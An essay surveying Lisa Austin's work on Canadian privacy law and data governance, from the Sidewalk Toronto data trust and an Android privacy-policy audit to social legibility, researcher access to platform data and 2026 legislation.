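The trust was never created. In its 2019 plan, Sidewalk proposed to be lead developer and lead data steward, and asked for another 190 acres. Within months, Waterfront Toronto, the public corporation in charge of the site, rejected much of the plan and reaffirmed that it would lead all digital governance and privacy matters, according to Communitech's *The Ambitious Venture of Sidewalk Labs*. The project collapsed in 2020. In *Data Trusts and the Governance of Smart Environments*, Austin and Lie (2021) looked for lessons in the trust's failure, as data trusts were becoming a more popular proposal.

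Other writers have given different reasons for the failure. The Centre for Free Expression (2019) objected that a vendor was defining the terms and proposing the rules for its own business, which made the trust look less than independent. Botero Arcila (2025) thinks worries about surveillance drove the project's political failure, but the underlying reason was the lack of a suitable legal framework. She argues that Canadian privacy law could not handle the data, reasonably limit its use or keep that use safe. If the vendor's role was the main problem, a public body could have designed a better trust, but on Botero Arcila's account that trust would still have lacked the law it needed. Austin and Lie's doubts about property and enforcement support her view, because those problems would remain whoever designed the trust.

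Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence have proposed a different model, the "bottom-up" data trust. People would pool the legal rights they already hold over their data, and a trustee with a duty to act in their interests would exercise those rights for them. They could choose among trusts with different aims, so that one might favour medical research and another strict privacy. Sidewalk's trust would have governed data about everyone who walked through the district, whether or not they had joined. Jessica Montgomery and Lawrence later raised a related concern in *Data Governance in the 21st century* (2021), warning that new uses of data generated in people's daily lives can further exclude them from decisions about it.

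The bottom-up model addresses part of Austin's complaint about consent by giving people bargaining power they lack when they deal with a company alone. It would have been hard to use at Quayside, though. A sensor that counts cyclists produces no record that any one cyclist has a right to, so cyclists would have had nothing to pool. Even if some residents pooled their rights, the company could still learn about their neighbourhood from everyone else. The model seems better suited to data that people can claim as their own, such as medical or banking records.

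### Checking privacy policies against apps

Austin and Lie have also studied whether companies describe their data practices accurately. *Towards Dynamic Transparency* (Austin and Lie, 2018) describes AppTrans, their prototype tool for checking Android apps against those apps' privacy policies. The federal Privacy Commissioner's office funded the project. Peter Yi Ping Sun, a student of Lie's, described the method in detail in a master's thesis, *Investigating the Effectiveness of Android Privacy Policies* (Sun, 2018). Sun and Wenjun Qiu then wrote about the legal implications with Austin and Lie in *Automating Accountability?* (Lie, Austin and colleagues, 2021), published in the *University of Toronto Law Journal*'s 2022 volume.

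The study covered location, contacts and device identifiers, which are codes that distinguish one phone from another. The researchers used a program called FlowDroid to search each app's code, without running it, for places where the app read one of these kinds of data and then sent it over the internet. This test was stricter than checking whether an app could read the data, since an app may use someone's location without sending it anywhere.

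Other software then checked whether the policy disclosed the collection. It first searched for keywords such as "GPS" or "address book". If it found none, it recorded that the policy didn't mention the collection. Otherwise, a machine learning classifier analyzed the relevant sentences. To train the classifiers, Sun paid online workers to label policies, showing each policy to five people and keeping only unanimous labels. In a sample of 35 policies on which the workers agreed, their labels matched a law graduate student's for 32.

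Sun measured accuracy with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 100 and combines two measures: how often the software is right when it assigns a policy to a category, and the share of that category's policies it finds. For location, the classifier scored 98.8 on policies that disclosed collection and 95.6 on those that didn't. For contacts, the scores were 94.3 and 90.7. Sun couldn't test the classifier for device identifiers because 178 of its training policies disclosed collection and only one didn't.

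The final sample consisted of apps from October 2014 that FlowDroid had caught sending data, matched with archived copies of their policies:

| Type of data | Apps found sending it | Policies that didn't disclose it | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | 404 | 217 | 53.7% |
| Contacts | 19 | 12 | 63.2% |
| Device identifier | 334 | 206 | 61.7% |

The project's headline figure, 59.5%, is the plain average of the three percentages, so the 19 apps that sent contacts count as much as the 404 that sent location. Pooling all the cases gives a similar 57.5%. But neither figure describes Android apps in general, since the sample left out apps that FlowDroid hadn't found sending data.

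The result for device identifiers is the least certain. The classifier had almost no examples of non-disclosure to learn from, so it probably contributed little, and most of the 206 omissions must have come from the keyword search. That search required the word "device" together with "ID" or "identifier", so a policy that disclosed collecting "your phone's serial number" would have counted as an omission. The location result is more reliable, and it shows that more than half the policies still left out something the app did.

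### The third party problem

The most important finding was that, on average, third-party code was involved in 86.6% of the omissions Sun found. App developers often build in this ready-made software from other companies to show advertisements or measure how people use the app. For location, the most common source was code from Flurry, an analytics company.

The third party problem is that the law relies on developers to tell users what an app collects, although, as Austin noted in her 2018 talk, developers may not know themselves. In 2022 Lie's group at the University of Toronto wrote that many developers had apparently neglected to read the third parties' privacy policies, or had trouble understanding them. A user who carefully reads and agrees to an app's policy may therefore be consenting to an unintentionally inaccurate description, a problem that better-informed users can't fix. The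 group had set out to help consumers, but concluded that automated analysis was also a way to hold companies to account, and that developers, regulators and large technology companies might all need it.

Sun estimated that most of a larger set of 32,808 policies were too difficult for about 26% of American adults to read, and that the most widely installed apps tended to have the least readable policies. About a quarter of developers used a template service to write their policies, but only one of the seven most popular services adequately covered the data practices specific to Android.

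Language models have improved greatly since 2018. A current model can read a whole policy, so a similar study today would not need the keyword search or thousands of paid labels. The model would also recognise a "serial number" as a device identifier. Policies that are themselves unclear would still be difficult to classify. Sun's workers disagreed on a third of the policies they read, sometimes because a policy denied collecting precise location but let advertisers use approximate location.

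Reading a privacy policy well also does not reveal what happens to data after it reaches a third party's servers. FlowDroid could show that an app sent someone's location to an advertising company, but not whether the company kept it, sold it or combined it with other records. In *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment*, Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner (2025) still considered both the legal and the technical means of holding third parties accountable inadequate. A safe sharing site would close part of this gap because the advertising company would never receive the data, but only if the company agreed to use one or the law required it to.

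## From privacy law to data governance and access to company data

Canadian privacy law deals mainly with two parties, a person and the organisation that collects her data. The advertising code that Lie's group found in so many apps belongs to a third party, which may pass the data on again. Austin raised this problem with the Ontario government in her submission with Hadfield. Ontario had no general privacy law of its own for companies. In its August 2020 discussion paper, *Ontario Private Sector Privacy Reform*, the government said it wanted one that would protect privacy and help local businesses innovate.

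### The submission to Ontario

Ontario had suggested that companies should not need consent in some cases. Austin had criticised consent for years, but she and Hadfield were wary of the idea. They agreed that consumers don't understand how companies collect, use and disclose their data. But they wanted companies that did not rely on consent to have reasonable practices and to be open about them, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute.

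This is better than dropping consent, but it depends on the word "reasonable", which Austin had already accused Canadian regulators of interpreting in favour of business. Openness might help a little, because outsiders can criticise a lax decision once they know about it, but it doesn't tell the regulator how to decide.

The submission's larger claim is that "personal information" no longer matches the way organisations process data. Austin and Hadfield thought that even newer legal tools, such as rules on de-identification, focus too much on the data and too little on the analysis or the computer system that runs it. A bank's transaction records are plainly personal information, yet a program that reads them and returns only an average with some noise added may reveal almost nothing about any customer. If the bank instead removes the names, decides that nobody could identify the customers,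 and gives another company the whole file, the law treats the file as harmless if the bank is right, and the customers bear the risk that it is wrong. A rule based on the type of data therefore treats the safer of these two uses as the more dangerous one.

Austin and Hadfield saw "a great opportunity" for new kinds of data governance that would be more democratic and would also let the public benefit from big data and machine learning. Their view concerns who should control the data that machine learning needs and does not address how governments should regulate the resulting AI models.

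Ontario published more detailed proposals in a white paper on 17 June 2021, which Mee describes in *New Ontario consultation on private sector privacy legislation*. Five years later, MLT Aikins' *Implications of Canada’s proposed privacy overhaul Bill C-36 for organizations* still named only Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec as provinces with private sector privacy laws.

Austin also kept working on more conventional reform. In February 2021, Austin and Slane told the federal justice minister that they saw promise in many of his department's ideas for changing the privacy law that covers government departments (*Public consultation on the Privacy Act*, 2021).

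### Social legibility

In a short 2022 comment in the journal *Surveillance & Society*, Austin argued that privacy should become one part of a wider system of data governance, and that this system should aim at "fair and just terms" of social legibility.

She took the word "legibility" from the political scientist James Scott, whose *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is about why ambitious state planning so often fails. Scott argued that before a government can tax, vaccinate or conscript people, it has to sort them into units that officials can see, count and track. The units can be people, villages, fields or trees. Social legibility means making part of the social world visible in this way in order to govern, and both states and companies can do it.

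Scott's best-known example is a forest. In the eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber the state could sell. Old mixed woodland was hard to measure, so they gradually replaced it with rows of a single species, which were easy to measure. The first crop did well, but later ones often did badly because the foresters had cleared away much of what kept the soil healthy. Local people also lost the fodder, firewood and medicinal plants they had gathered in the old woods.

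The forest example helps explain why Austin thinks privacy law focuses too narrowly on individuals. The foresters changed the villagers' lives without needing to record anything about any one villager. A company can do the same today with figures about a street or a neighbourhood.

She also thinks privacy law intervenes too late. It regulates the collection of data and what happens afterwards, but by then somebody has already chosen what to count and how to sort it. Following Scott, Austin says these choices help shape the world as well as describe it. Suppose a delivery firm starts recording how many parcels each driver delivers per hour. A driver who carries a heavy box upstairs for an elderly customer now looks slow. Before long, drivers stop giving this help, and the firm's records, which count only deliveries, become an accurate description of their work. Restricting who may see the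 records would not have prevented this.

Her third criticism is that the private sector no longer reliably protects people against bad government. Scott thought three things had held back authoritarian planners: a private sphere that the state could not enter, an economy too complex for it to manage, and elections. But companies now produce much of the data that governments use, as the Snowden documents made clear. They also use data to govern large parts of people's lives, often across borders, where democratic control is difficult.

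Austin doesn't think individual rights and compensation for harm are enough to restore those protections. She looks instead to the parts of law that help people act together, such as company law, which lets strangers pool their money and run a business. People may need new legal forms for making collective decisions about data. Data trusts are one candidate, but she thinks the debate about them is too narrow if it covers only trusts that manage their members' individual rights. She also wants reformers to learn from the people surveillance harms most.

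### Who decides about 33 million devices?

Austin tested these ideas on a Canadian case. In December 2021 news broke that the federal government had obtained information from 33 million mobile devices during a COVID-19 lockdown. Canada had about 38 million people. Campaigners called for stronger privacy laws with better consent rules and real penalties. Telus, one of the phone companies involved, replied that it had broken no law because the data were properly de-identified. It said its "Data for Good" programme existed to provide such data for socially useful purposes.

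A House of Commons committee held hearings and, in its May 2022 report, called for more transparency, consultation with the Privacy Commissioner even when data are de-identified, and a way for phone users to opt out.

Austin saw two separate problems here. First, no regulator oversaw the de-identification, so the public had to trust the companies to do it well. Better oversight could fix that. The harder problem was who would decide what the data was used for, whether the phone users, the government, the companies, or some other body. This problem would remain even if the companies had done everything perfectly. Her question "who decides?" refers to this problem, which she regards as one of legitimate authority.

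Privacy law's traditional answer is that the individual decides, within limits. Austin thinks it would fail to extend that answer by giving people rights over data that came from them but is no longer about them. Her example is the proposed opt-out. If there is no real risk of re-identification, someone who opts out gains no obvious privacy. They may just not want to take part in something they disagree with, much as they might refuse to buy clothes made with child labour. Austin takes that objection seriously, since people have a stake in whether society reflects their values, but she doesn't think it helps to call that stake privacy.

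Opting out can also affect other people. Suppose a health agency wants to know how many people in a district still travel to work during a lockdown, and 400 of the district's 1,000 phones belong to people who do. If half of those 400 opt out and nobody else does, the data will cover 800 phones, of which 200 belong to people who travel. The agency will estimate that 25% of people are travelling instead of 40%. It may then send the district too few tests, which affects everyone there, including those who stayed in the data. Austin mentions the risk of such gaps in public health data, but she leaves room for an opt-out as the default in some cases where a company shares data voluntarily, for charitable reasons.

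The fair information practices limit the use of data to the purpose for which a company collected it, and the woman gave Telus her location to make phone calls. A defender of privacy law could reasonably object that these practices already cover her complaint, which makes the line between privacy and other interests less clear than Austin suggests. But the rule on purposes currently stops applying once the data are no longer personal. Extending it would give each person a say only over her own small contribution to a statistic, while the government acts on the statistic as a whole.

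### Viljoen's theory and the meaning of "fair"

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen had reached a similar conclusion from the economics of data. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Viljoen (2021) argued that technology companies mostly want data in order to learn about populations, and that they can apply what they learn to anyone who shares the relevant features. In the lockdown example, a man who opts out, or who doesn't own a phone, still lives under rules that the government bases on his neighbours' movements. Viljoen calls this relation between people with something in common "horizontal", and the relation between a person and the company collecting her data "vertical". She argues that the usual reforms, which give people ownership of their data or stronger personal rights over it, fail because they deal only with vertical relations.

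Austin cites Viljoen, and both want more collective forms of decision-making. But Viljoen says more about what makes a use of data wrong. She considers it unjust when it creates or worsens social inequality, and she judges institutions by the standard of democratic equality. Austin's idea applies to more kinds of data, since it includes data about fields and forests. She also leaves more open who should decide, which might be a democratic institution in some cases and an individual, a company or a social group in others.

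Viljoen can condemn the insurer that raises prices in neighbourhoods where people buy a lot of sugar if those neighbourhoods are poorer, because the practice makes poor people poorer. Austin can explain why the practice matters even though the data identify nobody, and can ask who chose the neighbourhood as the unit and whether the residents could contest it. But she has not yet given a test for whether the higher price is fair.

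The main gap in Austin's account is that she doesn't say what to do when the concerns of a theory of fair and just terms conflict. She says such a theory would have to deal with participation, contestation, social values and social harms. Suppose a district votes to share its traffic data with the police, who then mostly stop members of a minority that voted against it. The decision was participatory but harmful, and Austin doesn't settle which matters more. It is also not obvious who belongs to the relevant group. Unlike a district's voters, the owners of 33 million phones have no assembly and little in common apart from owning a phone.

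Austin offered the comment as an outline of what others should work on, so it is unfair to expect a finished theory. But her own research suggests that the gap matters in practice. If Canadian regulators could interpret "reasonable" as "good for business", they could interpret "fair and just" the same way, unless the law gives them a more definite standard.

### A right to information held by companies

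In December 2023, during her year at Harvard, Austin published an essay on the right to information in the private sector. Such a right matters because people can't contest uses of data that they don't know about. In a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Right to Information in the Private Sector*, she wrote that the digital world should be "independently knowable and interrogated", with that ability "equitably distributed". She wanted law, policy and technology to build this in from the start, which fits her complaint that privacy law comes too late.

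A customer already has a right to see her own file, which helps if her address is wrong but wouldn't show her that an insurer charges her whole neighbourhood more. Even if all her neighbours asked for their files, they might not find this out, because the insurer's analysis used data that no longer identified any of them. The kind of right Austin describes would have to cover the analysis and its results.

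In May 2024, Austin and Nadah Feteih, a software engineer who had worked on privacy at Meta, held a workshop on the subject at Harvard. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's announcement, *Platforms and the right to information*, included questions about access alongside questions about privacy, confidentiality and justice.

Austin opened the day by asking what could justify access to data held by private companies. Most liberal democracies have freedom of information laws, which treat information held by governments as a public resource. She said that lawmakers were turning to different justifications for platforms, and compared three models of access for researchers:

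- The EU's Digital Services Act, which was already law, makes very large platforms and search engines share data with regulators and researchers.
- The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US Senate proposal, would require platforms to give researchers access.
- Canada's proposed Online Harms Act would also have required access for researchers.

Austin considered the Canadian model the least effective of the three, though the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of the workshop doesn't include her reasons. The Canadian bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

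Several speakers explained why researchers can't rely on companies' goodwill. Jeff Hall of the University of Kansas said more than 90% of social media studies depend on people's own reports of their use, which are notoriously unreliable. He also said companies afraid of lawsuits had stopped releasing data. Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed to the high price X, formerly Twitter, charges for access to its data, and to Meta's closure of CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking what spreads on its platforms. He contrasted this with medicine, where drug companies at first resisted sharing clinical trial results but shared much more after governments strengthened the law.

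Researchers also want different kinds of information. Hall needs detailed data on individual users over time. Swati Srivastava of Purdue University studies how platforms exercise power, and has sought their internal communications and details of how they are organised. This kind of research needs much less information about users, so a company can't easily cite its customers' privacy as a reason to refuse, though it could still cite commercial confidentiality.

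Austin asked the panel how researchers should handle the risks of access. Nicholas warned that gathering the data in one place could create "a honeypot for law enforcement". This objection is especially serious for Austin because much of her earlier work was about police obtaining records from companies without proper limits. A safe sharing site would reduce the number of copies because researchers would receive only results. But the police could still seek the records from whoever holds them, so a right to information would also need strict rules on police access.

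Srivastava worried about vetting. Somebody has to check that researchers are honest, and whoever does so gains some power over which questions they can ask. A government might reject a study of its own dealings with a platform. Vetting also fits poorly with Austin's demand for equal access, because a scheme open only to approved academics would exclude the residents in the insurance example, who might have the best reason to ask. One compromise would be to vet people who want detailed records and let anyone see results that carry little risk to individuals.

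The last panel asked whether data should belong to the public in some sense. Aziz Huq of the University of Chicago suggested a "public trust", like the legal doctrine under which a state must manage certain land for its residents' benefit. Ulises Mejias of SUNY Oswego raised the possibility of nationalising data, as Mexico did with its oil industry, but doubted that governments were now strong enough to challenge the technology companies. Under Huq's proposal, the clear answer to Austin's question "who decides?" would be the state. The proposal would suit her less well where the state itself is the problem, as in her work on surveillance.

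### Canadian legislation in late 2026

Canada has not adopted anything like this wider system of data governance, and PIPEDA is still in force. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada appears before Standing Committee on Access to Information* (2026), Commissioner Philippe Dufresne spoke to a parliamentary committee on 23 November 2026 about PIPEDA's rules on consent and appropriate purposes, and about how companies use personal information about a person or group to tailor prices. He plans to develop guidance on the subject in 2027.

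Bill C-36 is the government's third attempt at privacy reform in six years and is "still consent-based" (Fasken, *Bill C-36*, 2026). It would move oversight of companies from the Privacy Commissioner to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission (Gowling WLG, *Bill C-36 timeline of developments*, 2026). The digital bills before Parliament in late October included privacy reform, according to Geist (*The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, 2026).

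Canada also has no general AI law. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, died with it in January 2025, and C-36 contains no replacement, as DLA Piper (2026) explained. The government is instead pursuing narrower measures, including Bill C-34, which would ban social media accounts for children under 16. A Commons committee was still hearing witnesses on that bill at the start of December. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, one of those witnesses, the law professor Geist (2026), criticised how much the bill leaves to later regulations.
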